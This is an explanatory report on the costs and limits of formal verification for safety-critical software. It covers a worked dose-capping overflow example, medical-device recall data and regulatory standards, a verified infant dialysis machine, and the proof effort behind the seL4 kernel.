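# When formal verification is worth adopting for safety-critical biomedical and AI software, and when it is not

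## What formal verification is and what a proof guarantees

Formal verification uses mathematical proof or exhaustive search to show that a system satisfies a specification, under stated assumptions. A specification is a statement, in logic or a formal language, of what the system must do or never do. Alan Turing's 1949 paper "Checking a large routine" probably contains the first proof that a program is correct, according to *Software is infrastructure* (2025), a review of software failures and the case for verification. Engineers have since verified compilers, cryptographic libraries and operating-system kernels, but most programmers still rely on testing, which means running a program on chosen inputs and looking at the results.

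Unlike a test, which checks only the inputs someone chose, a proof covers every input the specification permits. It guarantees only the property in the specification, and only while the assumptions hold. Whether a proof is worth the effort in medicine and the life sciences depends on the property, the code and the method, since some methods take far more effort than others.

### A function that caps a dose

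Suppose a drug pump contains a small function that returns the dose to deliver. It takes three inputs, all whole numbers of micrograms: `given` is what the patient has already received today, `request` is the dose someone now asks for, and `limit` is the most the patient may receive in a day.

```
cap_dose(given, request, limit):
    total = given + request
    if total > limit:
        return limit - given
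    else:
        return request
```

Its specification consists of a precondition and a postcondition. The precondition, which must hold before the call, is that `given` lies between 0 and `limit` and `request` is not negative. The postcondition, which must hold afterwards, is that the result lies between 0 and `request` and that `given` plus the result does not exceed `limit`.

If the limit is 10,000 and the patient has already had 4,000, a request for 3,000 returns 3,000, and requests for 8,000 and 20,000 both return 6,000, as they should. A tester who tried these and the boundary case of 6,000 would find no error. But the pump's processor stores each number as a signed 16-bit integer, so the largest value it can hold is 32,767, and a larger sum wraps around to a negative number. If a nurse types an extra zero and requests 30,000, the total should be 34,000, but the processor computes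 −31,536. That is below the limit, so the function returns the full 30,000, and the patient ends the day with 34 milligrams against a limit of 10.

Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reported an error of this kind in binary search, a standard way of finding an item in a sorted list. Jon Bentley had proved a textbook version correct and then tested it, but the bug went unnoticed for two decades. The code added two positions in the list before halving the sum, which overflows on lists of about a billion items. Bentley's proof held for ideal whole numbers, which have no largest value. Bloch's own version in the Java library had the same flaw for about nine years before it broke someone's program.

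### The methods, from cheapest to most demanding

Static analyzers examine code without running it and flag possible errors. Any programmer can use one with little training. An analyzer would probably flag the addition in the dose function as a possible overflow, but it might also flag harmless additions. Kroening, Schrammel and Tautschnig (2023), in *The C Bounded Model Checker*, treat warnings from the static analysis in their tool, CBMC, as potential flaws that a second, more exact step must confirm. Some analyses do guarantee a simple built-in property. *Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay from Galois, a company that sells formal methods work, cites the borrow checker of the programming language Rust, which rules out memory errors in safe programs. Off-the-shelf analyzers have no built-in rule about daily dose limits.

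Design models address a different kind of mistake. A design model is a short formal description of how a system should work. Engineers check it separately from the code, usually by model checking, which automatically searches all states of the model, or all up to a bound, for a violation of a property. For example, a bedside terminal and the pump might both call the dose function. Each reads that the patient has had 4,000, and each approves another 6,000 before either records its dose. The patient receives 16,000 even though the function worked correctly both times. A model with two callers and one shared record would be enough to expose this, and the model checker would print the order of events that leads to it.

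This work requires abstraction, which not everyone finds easy. In *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, Brooker and Desai describe how Amazon Web Services (AWS) began with TLA+, a modeling language close to mathematics, and found that many engineers struggled to become productive in it. AWS then turned to P, in which developers describe a system as state machines that exchange messages. Checking a model helps only if the software matches it, so AWS later wrote a tool that compares the logs of running systems with the model.

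Bounded model checking works on the code itself. The tool unrolls each loop a fixed number of times, translates the program into one large logical formula, adds the claim that some property fails, and passes the result to a solver. For the dose function, the formula combines four conditions: the precondition holds, the processor adds in 16 bits, the result follows from the branch taken, and the postcondition is false. If the solver finds values that satisfy all four, they form a counterexample, a concrete input or sequence of events that violates the property. For example, it could return `given` = 4,000, `request` = 30,000, `limit` = 10,000, with a result of 30,000. Because the function has no loops, the search covers all of the permitted input combinations, about 17.6 trillion, without running any of them.

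The person using the tool still has to ask for the right check. Kroening and colleagues demonstrate CBMC on a nine-line function that computes an absolute value. The first run reports "verification successful" because they had not given the tool any property to verify. With the overflow check switched on, the solver finds the violation in about four milliseconds, and the tool can then print the failing input, −2,147,483,648.

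Ordinary developers can learn to write proofs with a model checker. They write a harness, a short piece of code much like a unit test, except that its inputs stand for all possible values. Tuttle reports in *Model Checking Memory Safety of Industrial Code* that more than 20 AWS developers wrote over 800 memory-safety proofs across more than 18 projects.

Property-based testing, which runs code on many generated inputs and checks a stated property each time, takes less effort than a proof and might well have caught the dose bug. About a third of all inputs that the precondition permits trigger the overflow, so a generator that draws from all of them would expose it within a few tries. The tests would never find it if the tester restricted the generator to plausible values, such as limits up to 10,000 and requests up to 20,000.

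Other bugs appear only on inputs that random testing rarely generates. *Kani* (Delmas, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) describes a function in Amazon's network software that failed only near the point where a number's encoding grows from one byte to two. More than 16.7 million runs with generated inputs missed the failure, but Kani, a bounded model checker, found it in 20 seconds. The paper lists eleven bugs that existing tests had missed, some of which heavy random testing had also missed. These cases probably make Kani look more effective than it is, because most of the paper's authors work at AWS, which builds the tool, and most of the projects had already chosen to use it. In another function of the same network software, random testing alone found the bug in under a minute.

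Loops can make bounded checking impractical. Delmas and colleagues tried it on Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor, which can loop up to 93 times on 64-bit numbers, and the check had not finished after an hour. They then supplied an invariant, a property that must hold in every state the system can reach (here, at every pass through the loop), and the check took about half a second. However, the solver could not prove the natural postcondition, that the result divides both inputs, so they settled for the weaker one that the result is positive.

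Deductive verification takes this second route from the start. The programmer writes preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants next to the code. A verifier such as Dafny, a programming language designed for the purpose, turns them into formulas for an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula over numbers, arrays and similar data can be satisfied. The result holds for any number of loop iterations. Here is the dose function after the fix:

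```
cap_dose(given, request, limit):
    room = limit - given
    if request > room:
        return room
    else:
        return request
```

The proof is short enough to follow by hand. Since `given` lies between 0 and `limit`, so does `room`, and the subtraction cannot overflow. If `request` exceeds `room`, the function returns `room`, which is at least 0 and less than `request`, and which brings the patient exactly to the limit. Otherwise it returns `request`, and `given` plus `request` is at most `given` plus `room`, which equals `limit`. The solver proves this by establishing that no values satisfy the precondition and violate the postcondition. A bounded model checker could also prove it, because there is no loop. Each call leaves the patient at or below the limit, as the next call's precondition requires. So "`given` never exceeds `limit`" is an invariant over any number of doses,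 provided the pump records each one and the limit stays the same.

Larger programs are harder to verify automatically. In *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025) interviewed people who do this work. Of the 29 whose answers they analyzed, 16 raised the speed of automated verifiers, mostly as a worry. Several described solvers that fail to reach an answer, leaving the engineer to guess whether the code, the specification or the tool is at fault.

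Proof assistants, such as Rocq (formerly Coq), Lean and Isabelle, are programs in which people write proofs and the machine checks every step. They can prove statements far too complex for a solver, such as that thousands of lines of kernel code match an abstract description of the kernel. They also require the most expertise, and large proofs have taken specialists years, although AI systems now write some of them. Using a proof assistant for the dose function would be wasted effort, since a solver can check it on its own.

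### What the proof leaves open

Suppose the programmer had instead written a postcondition that the result lies between 0 and `limit`. The fixed function satisfies it, since `room` never exceeds `limit`. A function that ignores `given` and returns the smaller of `request` and `limit` also satisfies it, so the solver would accept both. But the second function would let a patient who has had 4,000 receive another 10,000, and then another. This difference between what was proved and what the users needed is called the specification gap.

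The original postcondition is also incomplete, because a pump that always returns 0 meets it but gives the patient no pain relief. To exclude that pump, the specification must also require the result to equal either `request` or `limit` minus `given`. The Dafny tutorial makes the same point with an absolute-value function whose only postcondition is that the result is not negative. Overflow can also make the specification too weak. If the programmer writes "`given` plus the result does not exceed `limit`" using the pump's own 16-bit numbers, that sum wraps around as well, and the original faulty code passes.

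Even experienced teams leave gaps in their specifications. In a thesis at the University of Waterloo, Ji altered code slightly and checked whether it still met its specification. The method helped confirm 13 blind spots in one open-source codebase that uses formal verification and 21 in another. Tests can also be wrong. In a time-keeping library that Delmas and colleagues verified, an existing test asserted the buggy answer, apparently because its author had copied what the code produced. Delmas and colleagues caught the error because they took the postcondition from the documented data format instead.

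For many systems, nobody can write an adequate specification. Galois spent several years trying to formalize the PDF format, but the resulting description neither matched what PDF readers do nor settled what they should do. According to Galois, verification suits systems with a clear boundary, a mathematically simple specification that users agree on, and few changes that would disrupt that specification. The dose function fits this description, unlike a rule such as "the software should support good prescribing."

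A proof's guarantee also depends on its assumptions. If a doctor lowers the limit to 5,000 after the patient has had 8,000, the precondition is false, and the fixed function returns −3,000. The proof is still valid but offers no protection, because the calling code violated the precondition. Dafny would require verified calling code to prove the precondition first, but most callers are unverified. Eight of the 29 practitioners in Brugger and colleagues' study called the boundary between verified and unverified code a major difficulty.

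The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a proof's guarantee to hold. For the dose function, it includes the compiler, the processor, the solver, and whatever stops other code from overwriting `given`. *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions for seL4, a verified operating-system kernel. The proofs assume that about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code and about 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, that the hardware works correctly, and that attached devices do not overwrite the kernel's memory. The kernel's developers consider these assumptions far more likely to cause trouble than a mistake in the proof checker, whose trusted core is deliberately small.

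Lists like that get lost as people pass the results on. Galois' *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods* describes a proof of a cryptographic library that came with 30 or 40 written caveats. It also describes a familiar pattern in which engineers simplify the caveats, executives drop them, and the publicity department announces that the system has no bugs. A hospital that buys a "verified" pump may never see the caveats.

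### The case for biomedical software

In 2021 the Broad Institute of MIT and Harvard, a biomedical research center, held a workshop on what verified software could offer the life sciences. The workshop was meant for beginners, and its web page, FMIE's *Formal Methods for the Informal Engineer*, lists hands-on tutorials in Coq and the SMT solver Z3. The resulting paper, *Formal Methods for the Informal Engineer* (2021), makes five recommendations to help software project leaders use formal methods in planning and development, including the routine use of static analyzers. It names four candidate areas: patient data, genomic computation that runs many processes at once, hospital devices, and closed-loop laboratories, where a computer repeatedly measures an experiment and acts on it without waiting for a person.

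The advice on static analyzers is easy to accept because they cost little. The four areas are better read as hypotheses, since they came from discussion among the participants and the workshop's material was not specific to biology. The paper also took its success stories from any field that had them and did not report on verified biomedical systems in use.

Those hypotheses have to be tested case by case, and five questions separate the promising cases from the rest. Brugger and colleagues' interviews support most of these questions. Their sample leans toward enthusiasts, since 17 of the 30 people interviewed help build the tools they use, yet ten of the 29 included in the analysis raised cost relative to benefit as a barrier to adoption.

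1. Can anyone state the property exactly? Eleven of the 29 said verification works only with well-defined requirements, or is of little use without them.

2. How bad, and how reversible, is a violation? Criticality was the commonest criterion, with 22 of 29 naming it. Reversibility matters separately: a laboratory can rerun a corrupted analysis if it kept the raw data, but nobody can take back an injected overdose.

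3. Would cheaper checks miss it? Galois advises clients to do the cheap things first, and code review, ordinary tests and property-based testing all cost less than a proof. The dose bug would have fallen to a well-designed generator.

4. Is the code that matters small and stable? Every change can break a proof. The interviewees broadly agreed that verification suits "frozen" code, and pump software that changes monthly may still contain a dose limiter that nobody has touched in years.

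5. Who will write and maintain the proof? Nineteen of the 29 said the expertise required holds adoption back, and 12 raised the upkeep of proofs as code evolves. If the one specialist leaves, the next engineer who edits `cap_dose` has to repair the proof or delete it.

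## Medical-device failures and what regulators accept as evidence

Proofs about software can prevent only the failures that begin in software, so the case for verifying medical devices depends partly on how common those failures are. The main evidence comes from recalls, in which a manufacturer corrects or removes a device already on the market. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees recalls and publishes a short reason for each. Its most serious category, class I, covers defects with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. The US Government Accountability Office counted 3,934 recalls in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, all started by manufacturers (*Medical Device Recalls*, 2025). Recall records omit faults that nobody noticed or reported, and many entries are vague about the cause.

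### How many recalls begin in software

Wallace and Kuhn (2001), in *Failure Modes in Medical Device Software*, examined the FDA's records from 1983 to 1997. From 1983 to 1991, software accounted for 165 of 2,792 recalls, or 6%. They found 383 software recalls over the whole period, none of which involved a death or serious injury.

Software's share of recalls later rose. Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues (2013), in *Analysis of Safety-Critical Computer Failures in Medical Devices*, searched the descriptions of 5,294 recalls from 2006 to 2011 for computer-related terms and reviewed the matches by hand. They attributed 1,210 recalls to computer failures and 778 of those, or 14.7% of all recalls, to software. The software recalls were small, covering 19% of the 12 million devices in the computer-related group, while faults in hardware, batteries, sensors and displays covered 57%. Software caused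 14 of the 42 class I recalls in that group. Software faults were also easier to repair, since manufacturers fixed 80% of them with a new version or a patch.

In *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025) sorted 43,100 recalls by the root cause in FDA's records and attributed 9% to software. All the recalled devices had reached the market through the 510(k) route, which requires a manufacturer to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. High-risk devices go through a stricter review. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* (2023) lists software design as the cause of 21 of 193 recalls of these devices. Of the 43 class I recalls among them, only 2 came from software design, while 23 came from device design.

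Among recalls of devices that use AI, Chen and colleagues found a software cause in 75 of 162, or 46%. Excluding the 37 recalls that manufacturers were still investigating raises the share to 60%. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) reports a software cause in 85 of 113 recalls, or 75%, with examples including wrong drug doses and scans that were lost or went to several patients. The two studies classified causes differently, so the true share is uncertain, but it is clearly several times the share for devices in general.

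### Which causes a proof could exclude

The label "software" is too broad to show what a proof would have done. Wallace and Kuhn's old study is still useful because they tried to identify the fault behind each of 383 recalls and succeeded for 342. They did not ask whether formal verification would have helped with each type of fault, so the right-hand column below is an inference from their descriptions.

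| Type of fault | Share of 342 recalls | Could a proof exclude it? |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 43% | Often, if the requirement was right |
| Calculation, including overflow and rounding | 24% | Often, if the formula was right |
| Timing | 3% | Often, if the model includes time |
| Initialization and interfaces | 4% | Often |
| Side effects of a change | 6% | Only if someone repeats the proof after the change |
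| Data, such as wrong units or invalid input | 5% | Sometimes |
| Missing functions or documentation | 3% | Only if the specification calls for the function |
| Wrong requirements | 4% | No |
| Configuration, quality assurance, fault tolerance and other | 8% | Rarely |

Memory errors have no separate row because Wallace and Kuhn counted mistakes in pointers, indexing and memory management as logic faults. Verification tools handle these errors well because the property to check is the same in every program, so nobody has to write it from scratch.

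The first four rows add up to 74%, which is an upper bound on the share of software faults that proofs about code could have prevented. Wallace and Kuhn often could not tell whether the programmer had made a mistake or the requirements had omitted the situation, and they classified most such cases as logic. In one recall, a device that lost power and regained it defaulted to "off" and gave the operator false information. If the requirements did not cover a power cut, the code may have met them, and a proof would not have revealed the fault. If the old mix of faults still holds, 74% of software's 9% to 15% share of recalls is roughly 7% to 11% of all recalls. Proofs about code could have prevented at most that share, and probably much less.

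For most other recalls, a proof about the software is irrelevant. Alemzadeh and colleagues cite a defibrillator with a defective capacitor that could delay or prevent the shock. Better software might have detected the fault and warned someone, but verifying the existing code would not have fixed the capacitor.

The software in an AI device can also run exactly as written and still be wrong about the patient. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, linked 60 of 950 AI devices to 182 recalls, 109 of which involved diagnostic or measurement errors. After adjusting for medical specialty, type of manufacturer and year of clearance, they found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that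 the department could not confirm the study's numbers.

The newest study supports the link less firmly. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 devices, of which manufacturers had recalled 43. The recall rate was 7.8% among devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% among those with one. After adjustment for other device features, the estimated risk was 39% higher for devices with missing information about a study, but the uncertainty interval ran from 16% lower to 252% higher.

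Ren and colleagues also looked at the problems that users, manufacturers and regulators had reported for each device. Among the 43 recalled devices, 12 had reports of unexpected use, 11 of software problems and 10 of unexpected output. Some devices had more than one kind of report, and a report does not show what caused the recall. Still, verification can do little about unexpected use, and it helps with wrong output only where someone can define the correct output. The developers of one insulin delivery system avoided part of this difficulty by proving limits on the dose instead of the accuracy of the learned model.

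### What simpler tests would have found

Ordinary testing would also have caught many of the faults that a proof could exclude. Of the 342 recalls that Wallace and Kuhn classified, 109 had enough detail to show what triggered the failure. One condition or a combination of two triggered all but three of these failures. For example, a ventilator could fail when its altitude setting was 0 meters and the flow was below 2.2 liters per minute. The most complicated failure, in a pump, required four conditions: a patient had requested a dose, 31 days had passed, nobody had changed the pump's clock, and the battery was charged.

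This matters because covering every pair of values takes far fewer tests than covering every combination. A device with 20 settings, each with 10 possible values, has 100 quintillion combinations. But each test sets all 20 values, so it covers 190 pairs at once. Wallace and Kuhn cite a method that covers every pair in 180 tests, few enough for most manufacturers to run.

The result probably overstates what pairwise testing can do. The other 233 reports were too vague to judge, and they may include more faults with complex triggers, which are harder to describe. To catch a fault, the tester has to choose a value in the failing range, such as a flow below 2.2 liters, and know what the device should have done. Testing pairs of settings also doesn't test the order of events, and some failures appear only after a particular sequence.

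### What the standards ask for

ISO 14971, one of two international standards that shape most medical software, covers risk management. As Alemzadeh and colleagues describe it, manufacturers must identify foreseeable hazardous situations, estimate the risk of each, and control those risks through safety requirements and protective measures. They must also check that the measures work. A proof is well suited to this check because a protective measure is often a precise rule about what the device must never do.

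The other standard, IEC 62304 (*Medical device software*), covers how manufacturers develop and maintain software. It dates from 2006, and a 2015 amendment tied its three safety classes more closely to risk. Software is class A if it cannot contribute to a hazardous situation, or if safeguards outside the software keep the risk acceptable. Other software is class B if the worst likely harm is a minor injury, and class C if it is serious injury or death. Class B software needs a documented architecture and checks on its individual units, and class C also needs a detailed design for each unit. A hardware safeguard can therefore lower the class and reduce the work required, and it may cost less than formally verifying the code.

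The second edition of IEC 62304 will replace the classes with two levels, the higher of which merges B and C, according to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025). Johner Institute reports that committee members in Germany have discussed letting manufacturers restore some of that distinction in their own development plans. According to BSI, the British standards body, assessors would judge conformity by inspecting the documents that each level requires. IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026), updated in late October, still describes the edition as a draft that manufacturers cannot use to claim conformity.

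FDA divides its advice by the purpose of the software. For software inside a device, most of its 2002 *General Principles of Software Validation* still applies. Guidance from 2023 lists what manufacturers should submit before marketing, including unit and integration test results if a software failure could kill or seriously injure someone. In January 2025, FDA issued draft guidance on the data and documentation it expects for AI-enabled devices.

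FDA's newest guidance, *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026), covers the software that manufacturers use to make devices and manage quality. FDA issued it in February 2026 to replace a version from September 2025. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, it supersedes only section 6 of the 2002 document. The nonbinding guidance recommends that manufacturers separate features with a high process risk from the rest, and Hogan Lovells, a law firm, notes its emphasis on the least burdensome documentation. It would apply to a program that runs a syringe-filling line, but not to the dose function inside a pump.

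None of these published standards and guidance documents requires a formal proof or specifies which tests a manufacturer may drop after supplying one. A manufacturer can submit a proof as evidence but should expect to pay for the usual tests as well.

Aviation regulators give more credit for proofs than medical-device regulators do. DO-178C, the main standard for software in civil aircraft, sets verification objectives that are stricter for software whose failure would have worse consequences. Since 2011, its formal methods supplement, DO-333, has let developers meet many of those objectives by formal analysis instead of review or testing. The method must be sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when it might be false. Developers must also justify every assumption and show that their proofs cover all the requirements. They still run some tests on the real computer, since a proof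 about source code cannot show that the finished program works with the hardware. An aircraft manufacturer can therefore recover part of the cost of a proof by running fewer tests, but a device manufacturer cannot count on doing so.

The FDA has supported research on formal methods, mainly for infusion pumps, which deliver drugs or fluids at a controlled rate. Alemzadeh and colleagues counted 15 safety-critical computer-related recalls of these pumps, covering 945,300 devices, and 23 deaths in reports of computer-related problems with them. FDA guidance recommends that pump manufacturers submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A proof can be part of that evidence, as it was in the safety case for a neutron therapy machine.

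Researchers also wrote a hazard analysis and a set of safety requirements for a generic infusion pump, so that companies would not have to start from nothing. A team at the University of Pennsylvania and the FDA then took a reference model of a pump that lets patients request their own pain relief. They translated it into a form a model checker could search and checked it against the generic requirements. They generated code from the model, ran the code on a real pump and tested it against the model. Shared requirements remove some of the hardest work in verification, which is deciding what to prove, but the project did not create a new route to approval.

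### A dialysis machine for infants

*Formal Techniques in the Safety Analysis of Software Components* (Harrison, Freitas and colleagues, 2019) describes how a small hospital team used formal verification on a machine it had almost finished. The Newcastle Infant Dialysis and Ultrafiltration System treats babies who weigh less than 8 kilograms, some of whom have less than 100 milliliters of blood. Syringes draw out a little blood at a time, push it through a filter and return it. A hospital in Newcastle had used the machine experimentally for five years, and the team needed evidence for regulators before others could use it.

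About 4,500 lines of C and C++ control the machine, and their logic comes from a spreadsheet. Each row is a state, such as "the first syringe is stopped and the valve is set to flush", each column is an event, such as a stalled motor or a pressed key, and each cell gives the next state. With 93 states and 30 events, the table is too large to check reliably by eye but very small for a model checker. The developers had built the controller's data structure from the same spreadsheet, so a model based on it was unlikely to differ from the real logic. A specialist spent about seven hours writing the first model by hand, and a program then generated new versions from the spreadsheet.

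The properties came from the team's risk log, the file in which it recorded each hazard, the measure that controlled it and the evidence that the measure worked. One requirement was that during dialysis, whenever the syringe farther from the baby moves forward, the nearer one moves backward. A developer with no experience of formal methods drafted a rough if-then rule. The specialist listed the motor settings that counted as forward and backward, the developers confirmed the lists, and the specialist wrote:

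```
AG (Motor2 in M2FWD -> Motor1 in M1BCK)
```

`AG` means "in every state the controller can reach", and the arrow means "implies". The model checker found a counterexample five steps from the start. With no event waiting, the controller took its default step. Then someone pressed a key, the 12-volt supply went off and came back on, and the first motor stalled. This left both syringes in violation of the rule. The team judged this sequence acceptably safe, found several more counterexamples, and noticed that none of them happened during dialysis. The specialist had left out the condition "during dialysis", and the property held once it was added.

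Another requirement was that the machine stay in its normal cycle unless there was an error or user action. To find this cycle, the specialist used the model checker to test the claim that none existed. It returned a cycle as a counterexample, and the developers recognized it as the correct one. He then proved that each step in the cycle had only one possible next step.

The requirement that every error should lead to an error state was harder to satisfy. It failed when the alarm was inhibited, failed again because the team had wrongly listed one state as an error state, and failed in reset mode and in a state used for warm starts. The team considered each exception harmless and excluded it, so the property that finally passed was much weaker than the original requirement. A team under pressure could misuse this process by excluding cases until the property passed. To guard against this,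 the team had to write down why each exception was acceptable, and those reasons became part of the safety case.

The team checked 23 properties in a total of 1.7 seconds on a laptop. The risk log contained 252 requirements, and 47 of its protective measures relied at least partly on the results. Each entry linked a hazard, such as blood loss, to a rule, such as "the baby valve can only be open during dialysis", and linked that rule to the property that the checker had confirmed. The specialist could make most changes to the model during meetings and show the results immediately. Harder changes took less than an hour afterward. The model and properties did not cover lost or corrupted events, or the code that drives the motors and valves.

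The team also checked the C and C++ code itself, which took much more work. They first had to find a verifier that accepted both languages, rewrite parts of the code to follow stricter coding rules, and add preconditions and postconditions. The tool then generated 782 statements to prove, 721 of which it proved automatically. It could not prove 38 of the others, many of which involved operations on individual bits or floating-point numbers. Some of these led the tool's makers to improve it, and the team used the proof assistant Isabelle for the ones the designers considered crucial.

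This work turned up about 50 coding issues, including 8 potential bugs. Two of these could have had serious consequences if someone later compiled the code for a different processor, much as the dose function failed only on hardware with small integers. For one function with two one-byte inputs, the team ran the old and new versions on every possible input and found which inputs had produced wrong results. After tests and simulations, the risk team decided that the current machine was safe and recorded the problem for future versions.

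Neither analysis found a major flaw in the machine as built, and Harrison and colleagues do not report how regulators responded to the evidence. Checking the table was still worthwhile because it took at most a few days' work, covered sequences of events that the tests could easily have missed, and gave the team a clear record of its exceptions. The case for the code proofs is weaker, because the paper gives no figure for the effort and hardware safeguards already protected the baby against bubbles and clots. A team with a similar machine should check its table first, then apply the coding rules, and use proofs only for the few calculations that decide what the machine does next.

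## What proofs written by people cost: the seL4 kernel and other verified systems

The best records of what code proofs cost come from outside medicine, especially from the operating-system kernel seL4. A kernel is the part of an operating system with full control of the hardware, so a bug in it can damage every program on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, meaning it is very small and leaves device drivers, files and networking to ordinary programs. People wrote the proofs for seL4 and other verified systems of its generation by hand. AI has sharply cut the cost of such work since 2025.

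### What the seL4 team proved, and the effort it took

*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) explains how the proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. An abstract specification states what each operation does. An executable specification, which the team generated from a prototype, adds the data structures and algorithms. The third description is the C code that runs. The team used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that the C code does only what the executable specification allows, and that the executable specification does only what the abstract one allows. Most properties that hold for the short abstract specification therefore hold for the C code too.

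The team used this to prove that the kernel can stop one program from reading or changing another's data without permission. The team also showed that the compiled machine code matches the C, so nobody has to trust the compiler. The proofs cover only systems that run the kernel on a single processor core.

The seL4 kernel had 8,700 lines of C when the team finished the main proof in 2009, according to *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group that built the kernel. The proof covered 7,500 of those lines and was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for each line of verified code. Heiser (2026) reports in *seL4* that the proofs have since grown to well over a million lines.

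Writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years, and proving that the code met its specification took 20.5. About 9 of the 20.5 went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse, leaving between 11 and 12 for work specific to seL4. Later work, mainly on security and the machine code, brought the total to about 31 person-years by 2014.

Klein and colleagues put the cost of the kernel and its main proof at $362 per line of code. They estimate that a team using the same methods on a new kernel would need 8 person-years, or $127 per line. For comparison, they cite an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for software certified at the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating computer security. Even the highest level does not require a formal proof about the code itself.

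seL4 was therefore cheap by the standards of high-assurance software, although the comparison comes from its own developers and sets a research group's costs against a rule of thumb. By ordinary standards it was expensive. The proof made the project about ten times as large as writing the kernel alone, and even the hoped-for repeat would have made it nearly four times as large.

For that money the team found 144 bugs in the C code, on top of 16 found earlier. Many were typing errors or missed updates, but they were often serious enough to crash the kernel or open a security hole. In one place, the code compared a reply from the interrupt hardware with the wrong "nothing to report" value. The earlier 16 came from student projects and from adapting the kernel to another processor, not from a thorough test campaign, so these numbers don't show that testing would have missed the 144. The executable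 specification is better evidence that proof catches errors testing misses, because the team had tested it fairly well and the proof still exposed a surprising number of simple slips.

### What a change costs

A proof has to change with the code. The seL4 team kept its proofs up to date for years and recorded how much work several changes took.

| Change to seL4 | Work to repair the proof |
|---|---|
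| Small local optimization that took a day to write | 2 to 3 days |
| New system call that combines existing ones, also a day to write | About a week at most |
| Redesign of how the kernel picks the next program to run | 9 months |
| New kind of single-use permission, under 5% of the code | About 1 year, or 17% of the original proof effort |
| Interrupts, memory tables and address spaces, which added 37% to the prototype's code | 1.5 to 2 years, or 32% of the effort so far |

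The size of a change is a poor guide to how much proof work it requires. The single-use permissions were a small addition, but the kernel had to create and delete them in the middle of other operations, which broke invariants that proofs throughout the kernel relied on. Similarly, a feature that lets a doctor lower the daily limit might take a few lines of code, but it would break the dose function's invariant and every proof that used it.

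The effort of repairing proofs also affects which improvements reach users. In 2014, the fastest version of seL4's message-passing code took 188 processor cycles and the verified version took 227. Klein and colleagues saw no fundamental obstacle to verifying the faster code, but they did not expect every small gain to justify the work.

### Cheaper and more expensive projects

seL4 is one point in a wide range. Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems*, surveyed 32 verified systems that people actually use. CompCert, a compiler for the C language, took about 6 person-years. Its proof shows that the compiled program behaves as the source program does, so a proof about source code still applies to the result. HACL*, a cryptographic library of 31,000 lines, took less than one person-year.

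The software that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, has 150,000 lines of code. Verifying it took 250 person-years, partly because the analysts worked on finished code that had not been designed for proof. They raised about 2,000 comments, 40% of which led to minor changes or further checks, and found no major fault.

Some industrial teams say that verification saved them money. One team wrote about 350,000 lines of software for Lockheed's C-130J transport aircraft in SPARK, a programming language designed for proof. SPARK's tools immediately exposed errors that might otherwise have emerged only after very extensive testing, such as variables given a starting value only under some conditions. The teams behind an air-traffic control system, the Eurofighter's flight controls and a Dutch road tunnel also reported lower costs.

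These are the teams' own reports, and projects that lost money on verification had less reason to publish. Aircraft makers have to test exhaustively anyway, so finding errors early saves them more than it would save most companies. Medical-device manufacturers also pay for substantial testing, so their savings would fall somewhere in between.

Huang and colleagues found no verified healthcare system that met their criteria. The medical projects they found had checked design models rather than code. They also understate the effort of maintenance. They put the work of redoing the proof for one large new seL4 feature at less than 10% of the original effort, but the kernel's developers reported 32% for what appears to be the same change.

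### Bugs in verified systems

For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three verified research systems. Each system keeps copies of data on several servers and must make them agree even when machines fail. The researchers found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols that the proofs covered. They found many known protocol bugs in unverified systems, even mature ones.

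Eleven of the 16 bugs were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. One server crashed when a client's request arrived in more than one piece. Another applied an update again whenever the network delivered it twice, so old data could overwrite new. Three more bugs were in the verification tools, and two of those could make the tools accept incorrect programs. The last two were in specifications.

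The faulty components typically had only a few hundred lines of code, so testing them thoroughly is affordable. Fonseca and colleagues built tests aimed at these boundaries, which detected 13 of the 16 bugs. Anyone who pays for a proof should also budget for tests like these.

Jones (2017) objected to the study's comparison with unverified systems in a mailing-list discussion, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. He argued that the useful question is which technique produces the most reliable software for the same resources. The study cannot show this, because nobody gave a second team the same budget for testing.

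Testing of CompCert comes closer to an independent check. In 1977, critics argued that program proofs could never raise confidence, because programmers do not scrutinize them as mathematicians scrutinize theorems. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of how people build large proofs, treats CompCert as a counterexample. Researchers tested several C compilers with Csmith, which generates random programs to find ones that a compiler translates wrongly. They ran Csmith on CompCert for about six years of processor time, according to an extract in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*. CompCert's development version of early 2011 was the only compiler they tested in which they could find no wrong translations. The others all had bugs in their middle stages, where a compiler rearranges a program to make it faster. CompCert's proof covers those stages, but not its parser or linker.

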